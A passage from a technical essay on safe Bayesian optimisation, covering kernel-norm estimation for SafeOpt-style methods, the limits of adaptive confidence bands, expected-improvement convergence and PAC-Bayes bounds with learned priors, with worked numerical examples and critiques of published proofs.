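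A correct norm isn't enough if the kernel is wrong. When Fiedler and colleagues gave SafeOpt the right norm but a kernel with four times the true length scale, so that it expected the function to vary too slowly, SafeOpt again made unsafe queries. They report unsafe queries in 12.57 per cent of all runs and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43 per cent) for the worst function. These figures are inconsistent, since the worst function's rate can't be below the average, but either would be far above 1 per cent.

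### LoSBO and the reply to it

LoSBO stands for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation. It takes its safety rule from the slope example, with slope bound $L$ and noise bound $E$, and its way of choosing queries from SafeOpt. It adds $x$ to the safe set if some earlier reading $y_t$, taken at $x_t$, satisfies $y_t-E-L\,|x-x_t|\ge h$. The safety proof is a single line:

$$f(x)\;\ge\; f(x_t)-L\,|x-x_t|\;\ge\; y_t-E-L\,|x-x_t|\;\ge\; h.$$

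The slope bound gives the first inequality, the noise bound gives the second, and the third is the rule for adding $x$.

The Gaussian process still helps choose which safe input to try next, but it no longer affects which inputs count as safe. Users can therefore tune $\beta$ freely, even during a run. Fiedler and colleagues set it to 2, the value that caused many failures in SafeOpt, and LoSBO made no unsafe queries. LoSBO lacks SafeOpt's theoretical guarantee that exploration will make progress. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it explores badly on some unusual functions, though they found none in their experiments.

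Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) reply in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* that the slope and the noise bound are unknown too, and that estimating a slope bound is about as hard as estimating the norm. The objection is fair, and the experiments can't settle it, because LoSBO's slope bound also came from the test functions. The zeros in LoSBO's row confirm the proof but don't show that a user could have supplied that bound.

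The argument for LoSBO is that engineers can discuss a slope, because they may know how sensitive a process is to a setting. Hardly anyone has a sense of how large an RKHS norm should be. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* acknowledges that practitioners must judge the slope and noise bounds case by case.

The two groups disagree more deeply about estimation. As with the slope, Fiedler and colleagues reject it where every violation is harmful, because there is no tuning phase in which unsafe queries would be allowed. Tokmak and colleagues think that a system can estimate the norm as it goes, with a statistical guarantee on the estimate. (Others drop the norm and use conformal prediction to limit the share of unsafe queries, which is a weaker promise.)

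### Estimating the norm while exploring

The norm of the Gaussian process's mean function is the obvious estimate and can be calculated exactly, but it is usually too low when the system has little data, and rises toward the true norm as data accumulate. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) tried to correct for this in *PACSBO* by simulation. Their system generates many random functions that fit all the readings so far, calculates the norm of each, and sets $B$ above the average. The bound holds with high probability if the average norm of the simulated functions is at least as large as the true norm.

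In a toy example with a true norm of 1 and readings spread at random over the whole domain, the procedure required $B$ to be at least 5.71 after 5 readings, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. According to the paper, one can design functions that break the assumption, especially very rough functions with few readings. The paper leaves a proof of safety for the whole algorithm to future work.

Tokmak and colleagues supplied a proof in 2025, with a different assumption and a tighter bound. In each round, their system does the following:

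1. A neural network guesses the norm from the readings so far. This guess can only make the bound more cautious, and the formal guarantee doesn't depend on it.
2. The system generates 1,000 random functions. Each is a sum of about 500 copies of the kernel. The copies centred on past queries get whatever weights make the function fit the readings, and the rest get random centres and random weights between $-1$ and 1.
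3. It sorts the 1,000 norms, discards some of the largest, and takes the largest one left as $B$.
4. It runs a round of SafeOpt with this $B$, which also replaces the separate slope bound.

How many norms the system may discard depends on a result from optimisation theory called the scenario approach. Let $m$ be the number of simulated functions, and let $X$ be the number of heads in $m$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $\gamma$. The system may discard the $r$ largest norms as long as

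$$\Pr(X\le r)\le\kappa.$$

$\gamma$ is the accepted chance that $B$ is too low, and $\kappa$ is the accepted chance that the batch of simulated functions was misleading. Tokmak and colleagues use $\gamma=0.1$ and $\kappa=0.01$. With these values and 1,000 functions, the system can discard just under 80 of them.

This works if the true norm is one more draw from the distribution that produced the 1,000 simulated norms. It is then equally likely to take any place in the combined ranking, so the chance that it exceeds roughly the 80th largest simulated norm is about 8 per cent. The scenario result is a stricter version of this argument. It guarantees, with 99 per cent confidence over the random draw of the batch, that the chance of $B$ being too low is at most 10 per cent.

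The noise adds its own 1 per cent chance of failure. Overall, the guarantee is that, with 99 per cent confidence in the simulations, a whole run will have no unsafe queries with probability at least $0.9\times0.99$, or about 89 per cent. That would allow an unsafe query in roughly one run in nine, which is a lot for a machine that can hurt someone. A user could ask for smaller error rates, but exploration would then be slower.

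### Whose distribution is it?

All of this depends on Tokmak and colleagues' Assumption 2, which is that in every round, given the readings so far, the true function's norm and the simulated norms are independent draws from the same distribution. The 90 per cent therefore means something different from SafeOpt's confidence level. It is how often the bound would be high enough if the true function were drawn in the same way as the simulated ones, so it is an average over functions and need not hold for any particular one.

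The norms of the simulated functions depend on the range from which the designers choose to draw the random weights. Without noise, the squared norm of each simulated function is the sum of two parts. The first is the smallest squared norm that any function through the readings could have, which the data determine. The second comes from what the random weights add between and beyond the readings, and it makes up the whole squared norm before there are any readings. With 500 weights drawn uniformly between $-1$ and 1, the average squared norm is then $500/3$, so a typical norm is about 13. Drawing the weights between $-0.1$ and 0.1 would reduce it to about 1.3.

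Readings shrink the second part, but mainly near the places where the system took them. A safe explorer has no readings from the regions it hasn't yet certified, so the simulated functions there are about as rough as the designers made them. This is still much better than the first system in the slope example, which assumed that $f$ was no steeper anywhere than on the stretch it had already measured. The simulated functions can fall sharply beyond the last reading, though the system can't tell from its readings whether they fall sharply enough.

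In the main test of the bound, the estimate fell below the true norm for only two of 200 random functions, or 1 per cent, against the 10 per cent allowed. But the test functions closely resembled the simulated ones. Both were sums of random copies of the kernel, though the test functions had between 100 and 1,000 centres instead of about 500. Tokmak and colleagues then scaled the test functions to norms between 1 and 10, below the typical starting norm of about 13, so the bound typically started above the true norm. They also took the readings at random from the whole domain, which a safe explorer can't do. The test shows that the method works when its assumption is roughly true and the data are good. It doesn't show what happens when a function is much rougher than the simulated ones, or when its rough part lies outside the explored region.

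The other experiments are closer to real use. On an artificial function with a norm of 5, the new method stayed safe and found the best input, while SafeOpt explored too slowly with $B=25$ and made unsafe queries with $B=1$. The new method also stayed safe on six simulated control tasks, including a lunar lander and a walking robot with eight adjustable parameters. It then tuned the controller of a real Furuta pendulum, an inverted pendulum on a rotating arm, for 30 rounds without a failure. The pendulum experiment shows that the method is practical, but it is weak evidence about the failure rate, because a method that failed in one run out of three would still usually get through a single demonstration.

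Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in Assumption 2. They write that it "implies a sampling oracle", a way to draw samples from nature's own distribution, which nobody has. They "impose a prior on $f$" by generating random functions, and they conclude that the method is essentially Bayesian. They defend this by pointing out that a fixed bound $B$ is also prior knowledge, and that their prior covers a wide range of functions and adjusts to the data.

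This defence is right that both methods need an outside assumption, but the two assumptions fail in different ways. If a user declares $B=10$ and the true norm is 8, SafeOpt's guarantee holds for that function, regardless of what other functions exist. Assumption 2 provides no single number to check. To challenge it, an engineer would have to argue that their machine is not a typical draw from a particular procedure for generating random functions, and I doubt that this is easier than arguing about a norm.

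Tokmak and colleagues also let the system use local norms, calculated on small cubes around each reading, because a function may be smooth in one area and rough in another. They expect large norms "precisely in unsafe areas", so leaving those areas out allows faster exploration. But each cube also contains inputs the system hasn't tried, and Assumption 2 has to hold on every cube. The proof covers each cube separately and doesn't add up the chances of failure over all the cubes a run may use.

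### From one round to a whole run

The scenario argument covers any single round chosen in advance, but a safe run needs $B$ to be high enough in every round, and small chances of error can add up. If 20 rounds each had an independent 10 per cent chance of setting the bound too low, the chance of at least one such round would be 88 per cent. The rounds aren't independent here, because the true norm never changes and each round reuses earlier readings, but the proof still has to cover them all together.

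Appendix F.2 of the paper contains an argument meant to extend the guarantee from one fixed round to every round, but it doesn't work as printed. The argument assumes that in each round the system keeps the smaller of the old and new bounds, so $B$ never rises. It then uses the first round in which $B$ falls below the true norm to conclude that the chance of such a round ever occurring is no larger than the chance of an underestimate in one fixed round. This technique comes from proofs about noise, where the key inequality still holds at a round chosen using the data, whereas the scenario bound is guaranteed only for a round fixed in advance. Keeping the smaller bound also makes matters worse, because an underestimate in any round then persists for the rest of the run.

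Algorithm 3 in the main text has the opposite rule and keeps the old bound when the new one is smaller. Since the bound starts at $B_0=\infty$, it would stay infinite, and the system would never certify anything beyond its starting points. The bounds in the published plots tighten as data arrive, so the experiments presumably followed the appendix.

The printed rule would give a valid proof if the starting value were 0. The bound could then never fall below its value in the first round, so if that first value was high enough, all later ones would be too, and the 90 per cent for round one would cover the whole run. But readings could only raise the bound, and the guarantee would depend on the functions simulated in the first round, when the system had hardly any data.

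Another repair is to divide the accepted chance of error among the rounds. In a run of 20 rounds, each could be allowed 0.5 per cent instead of 10 per cent, which requires a higher $B$ and slows exploration. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) does this for a bound on measurement noise. Round $t$ gets a share $6\kappa/(\pi^2t^2)$ of the total $\kappa$, and the shares never add up to more than $\kappa$, however long the run lasts. The method divides only the chance of a misleading simulation, not the separate chance that the noise in a given round exceeds its bound. For the function itself, this later paper goes back to assuming that the norm is known.

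### Extrapolating from a dense sample

Data alone can establish a lower bound on a norm but never an upper bound. In the earlier example with two nearby inputs, readings of 1 at both prove only that the norm is at least 1.03. The norm would be much higher if the function dipped to $-1$ and back between the inputs. Any finite set of readings is consistent with some dip of this kind, and this limit follows from a general impossibility result for smoothness.

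Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, accept this limit and ask what further assumption would allow an estimate from above. The paper brings together authors from both sides of the dispute. It starts from an exact identity. Let $s$ be the function of smallest norm that passes through all the readings. Then

$$\|f\|_k^2=\|s\|_k^2+\|f-s\|_k^2.$$

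A computer can calculate the first term on the right. The second is unknown, but it shrinks as the readings become denser, and the method estimates it from how quickly $\|s\|_k^2$ levels off.

For example, suppose that halving the distance between readings raises $\|s\|_k^2$ from 3 to 3.5, and halving it again raises it to 3.75. Each gain is half the previous one. If this continues, $\|s\|_k^2$ will approach 4, so the norm of $f$ is about 2.

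A theorem justifies continuing the pattern. If $f$ is somewhat smoother than membership in the RKHS requires, the leftover norm $\|f-s\|_k$ shrinks at least as fast as a known type of power law in the spacing of the readings. Mathematicians call this faster convergence superconvergence. The user doesn't need to know exactly how smooth $f$ is, since the method fits the exponent to the data. One version of the method estimates the norm itself, and a more cautious version aims at an upper bound by adding up all the fitted future gains.

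The theorem describes the limit as the spacing goes to zero, but a user has to stop at some finite grid. Wenzel and colleagues therefore call the algorithms "to some extent heuristic" and compare them to the normal approximation in statistics, which is exact only in the limit.

They tried both versions on nine test functions, with up to 513 readings in one dimension and 6,561 in two. The true norm was available for the one-dimensional functions, and the estimates were very close to it. For $(x^2-1)^2$ with one of the rougher kernels, the true norm was 2.79682, the direct estimate 2.79939 and the upper estimate 2.80002. Wenzel and colleagues write that the cautious version always gave an upper bound, but in their results for $\sin(2\pi x)$ with the roughest kernel, it gave 4.49873 when the true norm was 4.49880. The error is far too small to matter in practice, but it shows that the estimate,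 though excellent, is not a guaranteed bound.

They also estimated the norm of a chemical reactor's controller, which is software that solves an optimisation problem at every step. A faster approximation can replace the controller if the error stays within a known limit, and calculating that limit requires the norm. The direct estimate was 45.96. They built an approximation from 50 random points, compared it with the original controller on a 100 by 100 grid, and found no violation of the error limit. The method suits this task because evaluating the controller only means running a program, so a bad input harms nobody.

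The method assumes that all evaluations are safe and noise-free, and Wenzel and colleagues leave noisy or restricted evaluations to future work. It also needs a dense grid over the whole domain, which limits it to problems with few dimensions. A safe explorer can't provide such a grid. In the slope example, the explorer could place hundreds of points between 0 and 0.4, and the norm would level off as the grid became finer. The estimate could be accurate for that stretch, but none of the readings would reveal the drop that begins at 0.4.

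## Why smoothness cannot be certified from the data alone

The explorer in the slope example missed the drop because it had no readings from beyond 0.4. Readings from the whole domain would have revealed that drop, but they could not in general certify that a curve is smooth. Noise can hide a rough feature even where the system has already taken readings. Statisticians proved this while studying confidence bands.

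A confidence band is a strip around an estimated curve that should contain the whole true curve with a stated probability, such as 95 per cent. Ideally it would be narrow when the curve is smooth and wide when the curve is rough, without anyone having to say beforehand which kind of curve it is. Statisticians call such a band adaptive. They call a band honest over a class of curves $\mathcal F$ if it keeps its coverage even for the worst curve in the class:

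$$\inf_{f\in\mathcal F} P_f\big(f(x)\in C_n(x)\ \text{for every } x\big)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha.$$

Here $C_n(x)$ is the band's interval at $x$, computed from $n$ readings, and $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of error. Many of the theorems require this condition only in the limit of large $n$.

### Low's theorem

Statisticians measure smoothness by a number $s$. Roughly, $s=1$ means that the slope is bounded, and $s=2$ means that the slope itself changes at a bounded rate. An analyst who knows $s$ and the bound can estimate the curve so that the largest error anywhere is about a constant times

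$$r_n(s)=\left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^{s/(2s+1)}.$$

With a million readings, this rate is 0.024 for $s=1$ and 0.011 for $s=2$, so the error is about half as large for the smoother curve. Some estimators achieve the better rate without being given $s$. Lepski's method, for example, compares estimates made with different amounts of smoothing.

Honest confidence bands can't adapt to unknown smoothness. *On nonparametric confidence intervals* (Low, 1997) proves a related result for intervals: honest intervals for a probability density that are designed to adapt to its smoothness shrink no faster than fixed-length intervals set for the roughest density in the class. *An Adaptation Theory for Nonparametric Confidence Intervals* (Cai and Low, 2004) develops this into a general theory of how short adaptive intervals can be. *On Adaptive Inference and Confidence Bands* (Hoffmann and Nickl, 2011)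 states the result for whole bands, using a smooth class contained in a rougher one. If a band is honest over the rough class, its worst average width over the smooth class, divided by the rate $r_n$ for smooth curves, grows without limit as data accumulate.

An analyst can have a very good estimate and be unable to prove that it is good. Hoffmann and Nickl quote Robins and van der Vaart's remark that an adaptive estimator "does not reveal which model it adapts to".

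### Hiding a bump

The proofs work by hiding a bump in the noise. Suppose there are 1,000 equally spaced readings of a curve on $[0,1]$, each with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1. The true curve is zero everywhere, except possibly for a single bump of width 0.01 and height 0.5.

The bump raises the sum of its ten readings by 5. The standard deviation of that sum is $\sqrt{10}\approx 3.16$, so the signal is about 1.6 standard deviations, which would be weak evidence even if the analyst knew where to look. Without knowing, the analyst has to compare 100 such sums, and noise alone typically puts the highest about 2.5 standard deviations above zero. The real bump usually doesn't produce the highest sum. If the analyst raises an alarm only when some sum exceeds 3.28 standard deviations, which limits false alarms to 5 per cent, a bumpy curve will set off the alarm about 9 per cent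 of the time.

A cleverer test can't do much better. Pick one of the 100 bump positions at random and compare the resulting data with data from the flat curve. The probability of any event can differ between the two by at most

$$\frac12\sqrt{\frac{e^{2.5}-1}{100}}\approx 0.17,$$

where 2.5 is the square of the bump's signal.

Suppose a procedure certifies smoothness and reports a narrow band in 95 per cent of datasets from the flat curve. This band could be a horizontal strip about 0.12 wide, which would be enough if the analyst knew the curve was constant. The procedure must then also report such a strip in at least 78 per cent of datasets from bumpy curves, averaged over the bump's position. Those strips are all wrong, because none can contain both the base and the top of the bump. Average coverage for the bumpy curves is therefore at most 22 per cent, instead of the stated 95 per cent.

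To keep its stated coverage, a band must allow for a bump, which often makes it wide even when the true curve is flat. By the same calculation, a band with 95 per cent coverage for the flat curve and for all 100 bumpy ones must be at least 0.5 wide somewhere in at least 73 per cent of datasets from the flat curve.

The example also shows why estimation is easier. An estimator that draws a flat line unless it sees clear evidence of a bump is very accurate when the curve is flat. When there is a hidden bump, it is wrong by 0.5, but an error of that size is hard to avoid for curves that may have such bumps. The estimator therefore does well by the standards of each class, even though nobody can tell from the data which standard applies.

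In 10,000 readings, a bump that covers 100 of them and produces a signal of 5 standard deviations is easy to see, but a bump of the same height and a tenth as wide would be hidden. Only a declared limit on roughness stops the bumps from getting thinner. If the slope can't exceed $L$, a bump of height $h$ must be at least $2h/L$ wide, so the square of its signal is at least proportional to $nh^3/L$. The bump stays hidden while this is below roughly the logarithm of the number of places it could be. Solving for $h$ gives about $(L\log n/n)^{1/3}$, and an honest band can't be much narrower than that.

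In *Adaptive Confidence Bands*, Genovese and Wasserman prove a bound of this form for regression and show that a fixed-width band achieves it up to logarithmic factors. The data determine where the band lies, but its width comes from the declared slope limit $L$. Making $L$ eight times higher makes the band about twice as wide. They call the widths "essentially arbitrary" because assumptions about roughness are hard to check.

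### Bands that become valid at an unknown time

One way around Low's theorem is to drop honesty. Hoffmann and Nickl show that some adaptive bands eventually reach their stated coverage for every fixed curve in the rough class. They call these bands "dishonest" because the number of readings needed depends on the unknown curve. Someone with 1,000 readings therefore can't know whether that is enough. It isn't enough for the curve with the hidden bump, and a thinner bump would require even more readings.

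A dishonest confidence band may be acceptable to a scientist who can wait and revise, but a system that must be certified before its next action needs a guarantee that the band's coverage already holds.

### Excluding the deceptive curves

The other way is to keep honesty but guarantee it for fewer functions. In *Honest adaptive confidence bands and self-similar functions*, Bull (2011) calls a function "deceptive" if it appears to belong to one smoothness class but belongs to a rougher one. Adaptation becomes possible if an analyst can exclude deceptive functions.

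Hoffmann and Nickl exclude rough curves that are too close to a smooth one. For two classes with a known bound on the size of the curves, they prove that honest adaptive bands exist if and only if the gap this leaves between the classes is at least of the order at which a statistical test can tell them apart. In the example, this means assuming that the bump is either absent or tall. A bump covering ten readings has to be about 1.6 high for the test with 5 per cent false alarms to detect it 95 per cent of the time. The gap needed shrinks as data accumulate, but the data in hand can't confirm that the curve isn't one of those excluded, because those curves look smooth.

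Giné and Nickl used a different condition, called self-similarity, in *Confidence bands in density estimation* (2010). It requires a curve to be about as rough at fine scales, which the analyst can't see, as it is at coarse scales. Let $K_jf$ be the curve after smoothing over windows of width $2^{-j}$. In the version that Armstrong (2018), in *Adaptation Bounds for Confidence Bands under Self-Similarity*, analyses, the error that smoothing causes must satisfy

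$$\varepsilon B\,2^{-js}\ \le\ \sup_x|K_jf(x)-f(x)|\ \le\ C B\,2^{-js}$$

at every scale from some starting point onwards. $B$ limits the roughness, $C$ is a constant that depends on the smoothing method, and $\varepsilon$ is the self-similarity constant. The upper limit follows from ordinary smoothness. The lower limit is the new assumption, and it lets an analyst use coarse scales to bound the error at fine ones.

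For instance, take $s=1$ and $C=1$, and suppose smoothing over windows of width 1/16 causes an error of 0.1. With windows eight times narrower, the error is at most $0.1/(8\varepsilon)$. This bound is 0.025 if $\varepsilon=1/2$, but 0.25 if $\varepsilon=1/20$.

The condition also excludes the hidden bump. If the bump is a triangle, its sides have a slope of 100. With $\varepsilon=1/2$, a self-similar curve that steep would have an error of at least 3 when smoothed over windows of width 1/16, but the bump's error is at most 0.5.

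Bull gives two arguments for assuming self-similarity. First, the assumption is nearly as weak as possible, because weakening his version even slightly makes adaptation over a continuous range of smoothness impossible, including for dishonest bands. Second, self-similar functions are typical, in that a function whose components are drawn at random in a certain natural way is self-similar for some $\varepsilon$ with probability one.

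The second argument has three weaknesses. It allows $\varepsilon$ to be as small as the function requires, while a band needs a particular value. It also depends on the distribution from which real functions are drawn, as Assumption 2 did in the method of Tokmak and colleagues. And ordinary curves can be exceptional in the mathematical sense. In *Locally Adaptive Confidence Bands*, Patschkowski and Rohde (2016) wanted bands that adapt separately to each part of a density. They found that imposing self-similarity on every interval in the obvious way would exclude the triangular density, because its sides are straight lines, along with any density that has a flat stretch. They had to relax the condition to include these densities.

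### Can the data supply the new constant?

The analyst must now declare $\varepsilon$ instead of the smoothness $s$. Armstrong proved that the data can't supply $\varepsilon$. Any band that adapts under self-similarity must be wider by a factor proportional to $\varepsilon^{-1/(2s+1)}$, and he constructed a band that achieves this up to a constant. For $s=1$, lowering $\varepsilon$ from 1/2 to 1/16 roughly doubles the width. An analyst who wants to be safe against small values of $\varepsilon$ must accept the wider band even if the true curve satisfies the condition with a much larger value.

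Collecting more data doesn't remove the factor. Armstrong contrasts this with confidence intervals for an ordinary average, which also need a constant that limits how extreme the observations can be. With enough observations, the choice of that constant stops affecting the width of the interval, but the choice of $\varepsilon$ always matters.

The data can sometimes refute a proposed $\varepsilon$, for instance by showing a large spike on an otherwise calm curve, but they can't confirm one, because the condition covers scales too fine to see. Bull suggests setting the constants by knowledge of the field or by convention, as people do with the 95 per cent confidence level. Knowledge of the field is a good basis where it exists. The comparison with 95 per cent is less convincing, because a confidence level is a choice about how much risk to accept, whereas $\varepsilon$ is a claim about the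 curve and can be false.

An assumption about a function's shape is sometimes easier to justify than one about its smoothness. Low noted that adaptive intervals can improve on fixed ones when the density satisfies a shape restriction. A curve that can only rise, for example, can't have a bump. A small enough violation of this assumption would be undetectable in the data too, but an engineer may have a physical reason to believe that more of an input never produces less of an output.

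### Covering a simpler curve

Genovese and Wasserman change what the band guarantees instead of restricting the curves. Their band has to contain either the true curve or a simpler surrogate that keeps its main features. The surrogate replaces the true curve only when the two are close on average but far apart at some point, which happens when they differ by isolated spikes. Their procedure tests simple models in turn, keeps the simplest one that isn't rejected, and draws a band around it. The band is at most twice as wide as the narrowest possible.

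A band designed to cover either the true curve or a simpler surrogate needs no assumption that the curve is smooth, and it resembles what many analysts already do when they fit a simple model and check it. But the user doesn't know which of the two the band covers. That may not matter to someone who wants the general trend, but the surrogate may leave out a narrow dip below a safety threshold.

### The state of the problem in 2026

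Recent work on binary regression shows how far adaptation now goes. Each observation has features $x$ and a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient recovered. The unknown curve $f(x)$ is the probability of "yes" given $x$.

Without assumptions, data can establish very little about the true probability $f(x)$ for a patient with features $x$. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, studied intervals for $f(x)$ that must be valid for every distribution, with coverage required only on average over new cases. Her theorem implies that if the true probability is 0.5 for everyone, 90 per cent intervals must have an average length of at least 0.9, however many observations there are. If no two patients have exactly the same features, no dataset can distinguish a population where everyone has a 50 per cent chance of recovery from a thoroughly mixed one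 where half are certain to recover and half are certain not to.

Assuming some minimum smoothness $s$ helps, especially if the guarantee concerns average error. Bull and Nickl (2011), in *Adaptive Confidence Sets in L^2*, study sets that limit the root-mean-square distance between the estimate and the true curve. An analyst can estimate this distance more accurately than the error at the worst point, so honest sets can adapt to any smoothness between $s$ and just under $2s$ without excluding any rough curves that are too close to smooth ones. Over a wider range, the analyst must again exclude those curves.

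*Adaptive Confidence Sets for Binary Regression without Design Smoothness* (Aronow and Lopatto, 2026) proves that the same factor of two applies to binary regression even when the observations are spread very unevenly over the features. An earlier method by Mukherjee and Sen required the density of observations to be more than twice as smooth as the smoothest curve considered. Aronow and Lopatto need only known upper and lower limits on that density, so that no region gets less than a fixed share of the observations. They also prove that, for ranges wider than a factor of two, no method can reduce the order of the gap that has to be excluded.

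This removes one hard-to-check assumption, but others remain. Aronow and Lopatto treat the limit on the curve's roughness and both limits on the density as known. A safe explorer would immediately violate the lower limit on density, because it takes no observations in regions it hasn't certified. The guarantee is also weaker than a band's, because it limits only the average error. The bump of height 0.5 and width 0.01 changes the root-mean-square distance by only 0.05, so such a set can contain both the flat curve and the bumpy one.

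### An optimiser that stops looking

The discussion so far has assumed readings from across the whole domain, including places where the analyst expected to find nothing. An optimiser chooses where to take its readings, so a wrong estimate of smoothness can keep it from ever taking the reading that would correct the estimate. Bull (2011), in *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms*, proved this for expected improvement, a popular method for minimising a function that takes a lot of time or money to evaluate.

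The method models the function with a Gaussian process and queries the point with the largest expected improvement on the lowest value found so far. It needs a scale $\sigma$ for how much the function varies. Users often let the algorithm estimate $\sigma$ from its own readings by maximum likelihood, which chooses the value that makes the data most probable. Bull shows that this version can fail even with noise-free readings. For any probability below 1, there is a smooth function on which, with at least that probability, the algorithm never queries a point whose value is within some fixed distance of the minimum.

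The fault lies in the maximum-likelihood estimate of $\sigma$, given by $\hat\sigma_n^2=\hat R_n^2/n$, where $\hat R_n$ is the norm of the smoothest function through the readings. That norm can't exceed the true function's norm $R$, so $\hat\sigma_n$ is at most $R/\sqrt n$. The algorithm's estimated uncertainty about places it has never visited therefore shrinks merely because it has taken more readings elsewhere.

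Suppose $R=1$ and an unvisited region is worth a query only if its value lies at least 0.5 below the model's prediction. For a point far from all the data, that gap is at least 2.5 estimated standard deviations after 25 readings, and its probability under the model is at most about 0.6 per cent. After 100 readings, the gap is at least 5 standard deviations and the probability is below one in three million. Small refinements near the best known point soon look more promising than any distant region, and each refinement lowers $\hat\sigma_n$ further.

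Bull calls his example of such a function reasonable to optimise, but it has flat stretches, and a function with flat stretches has probability zero under the Gaussian process.

Bull offers two repairs. The first is to use $\hat R_n$ itself as the scale, without dividing by $\sqrt n$, and to have the algorithm explore everywhere if all its readings are equal. The algorithm then converges for every function in the class, at the same rate that Bull proves for a fixed $\sigma$. But the guarantee holds for each function separately, not uniformly over all functions up to a given norm, because a function can vary little in the data and still have a spike where the algorithm hasn't yet looked. The second repair is to choose a small share of the queries at random, perhaps one in ten or one in a hundred. For kernels of finite smoothness, this gives a nearly optimal rate for all functions up to any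 given norm, even with the faulty estimate of $\sigma$. A safe explorer can't use this repair, because a random query may be unsafe.

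## PAC-Bayes bounds with a prior learned from data

In the safe-exploration methods, the guarantee relied on an assumption drawn from the system's data, and it failed if the estimated norm was too low. A PAC-Bayes bound ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") is an upper limit on how often a trained classifier will be wrong on new cases. The bound depends on how the classifier compares with a reference distribution, called the prior. A poor prior makes the bound loose but not false, so nobody has to show that the prior is right. However, the prior must not depend on the data used to score the classifier.

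### The bound and its terms

A learning algorithm receives a sample $S$ of $n$ labelled examples, drawn i.i.d. from an unknown source. PAC-Bayes bounds apply to randomised classifiers, which draw a fresh classifier $h$ from a distribution $Q$ each time they label an input. For a neural network, this usually means adding random noise to the weights. The algorithm may choose $Q$, called the posterior, after seeing the data. The prior $P$ is another distribution over the same classifiers. These names are misleading because the posterior doesn't have to come from the prior by Bayes' theorem, as Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) explain in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*.

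Let $\hat r_S(Q)$ be the average error of the randomised classifier on the sample and $r(Q)$ its average error on new examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sample, the PAC-Bayes-kl bound holds for every $Q$ at once:

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat r_S(Q)\,\|\,r(Q)\big)\ \le\ \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{n}.$$

On the left, $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)=q\ln\frac qp+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$ measures how far apart the error rates $q$ and $p$ are, and is zero when they are equal. The certificate is the largest value of $r(Q)$ that satisfies the inequality.

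On the right, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ measures how far the posterior is from the prior. It is the average of $\ln\big(Q(h)/P(h)\big)$ over classifiers $h$ drawn from $Q$. If the prior gives a classifier probability 1/1000 and the posterior always picks it, the divergence is $\ln 1000$, about 6.9. An algorithm that fits its data closely usually produces a posterior far from a prior chosen in advance, so this term is often the largest.

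The bound applies to the error averaged over future inputs and random draws of $h$. As with average coverage, the error can be much higher on a small group of inputs than on the rest.

### Where the proof needs independence

Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, list the inequalities that most PAC-Bayes proofs share. For this bound, write $g(h)=n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat r_S(h)\|r(h))$ for a single classifier $h$. The proof then takes four steps:

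1. Because kl is convex, $n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat r_S(Q)\|r(Q))$ is at most the average of $g(h)$ over $Q$.
2. For any two distributions, the average of $g$ over $Q$ is at most $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln \mathbb E_{h\sim P}\,e^{g(h)}$.
3. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the quantity $\mathbb E_{h\sim P}\,e^{g(h)}$ is at most $1/\delta$ times its average over all possible samples.
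4. That average is at most $2\sqrt n$. To show this, swap the order of averaging: fix a classifier, average over samples, and only then average over classifiers drawn from $P$. For a fixed classifier, mistakes on $n$ fresh examples behave like $n$ coin tosses, and Andreas Maurer proved in 2004 that the average of $e^{g(h)}$ is then at most $2\sqrt n$.

The posterior appears only in the first two steps, which hold for every sample, so it can depend on the data in any way. The swap in the fourth step works only if $P$ is the same distribution for every sample, because otherwise there is no fixed classifier to average over.

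The bound can fail badly if the prior is chosen using the same examples on which the error is measured. Suppose the labels are fair coin flips, so that every classifier is wrong half the time on new examples, and no input appears twice. An algorithm memorises the labels of its 50,000 training examples and guesses at random on everything else, so its error on the sample is 0. Setting the prior equal to this posterior makes the divergence 0 too. With $\delta=0.05$, the formula then gives an upper bound of 0.02 per cent on the error, although the true error is 50 per cent.

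In the fourth step, every classifier drawn from this prior makes no errors on the sample but has a true error of one half. So $e^{g(h)}$ equals $2^{50{,}000}$, but the proof needed its average to be at most 447. The calculation has the same fault as Roxanne's notebook, which is that it would have given the same result whatever the labels were.

With a legitimate prior, the formula gives an almost exactly correct certificate for the memoriser. Suppose the prior labels every possible input by a coin flip. The posterior differs from it only on the 50,000 memorised inputs, each of which adds $\ln 2$ to the divergence, for a total of about 34,657. The certificate is then 50.01 per cent.

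### What a learned prior gains

The usual way to learn a prior from data while keeping the bound valid is to split the sample, using one part to train the prior and the other to evaluate the posterior. The prior is then independent of the evaluation data, so the theorem applies unchanged, with $n$ equal to the number of evaluation points.

A simpler version of the bound makes the arithmetic easier:

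$$r(Q)\ \le\ \hat r_S(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

Suppose there are 50,000 examples, the error on the scoring data is 2 per cent, and $\delta=0.05$. With a prior fixed in advance and a divergence of 5,000, the square-root term is about 0.224 and the certificate is about 24 per cent. If half the data are used to train the prior, the divergence might be only 50. The certificate then falls to about 5.4 per cent, even though only half as many examples are left to score the classifier.

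The table adds the results from the kl form, which is always at least as tight. It also gives the certificates for a prior used without further training and for an ordinary held-out test of a single classifier.

| Method | Scoring points | Divergence | Square-root form | kl form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior fixed in advance | 50,000 | 5,000 | 24.4% | 15.1% |
| Prior learned on half the data | 25,000 | 50 | 5.4% | 3.1% |
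| Learned prior used unchanged | 25,000 | 0 | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| Ordinary held-out test | 25,000 | – | 2.8% | 2.2% |

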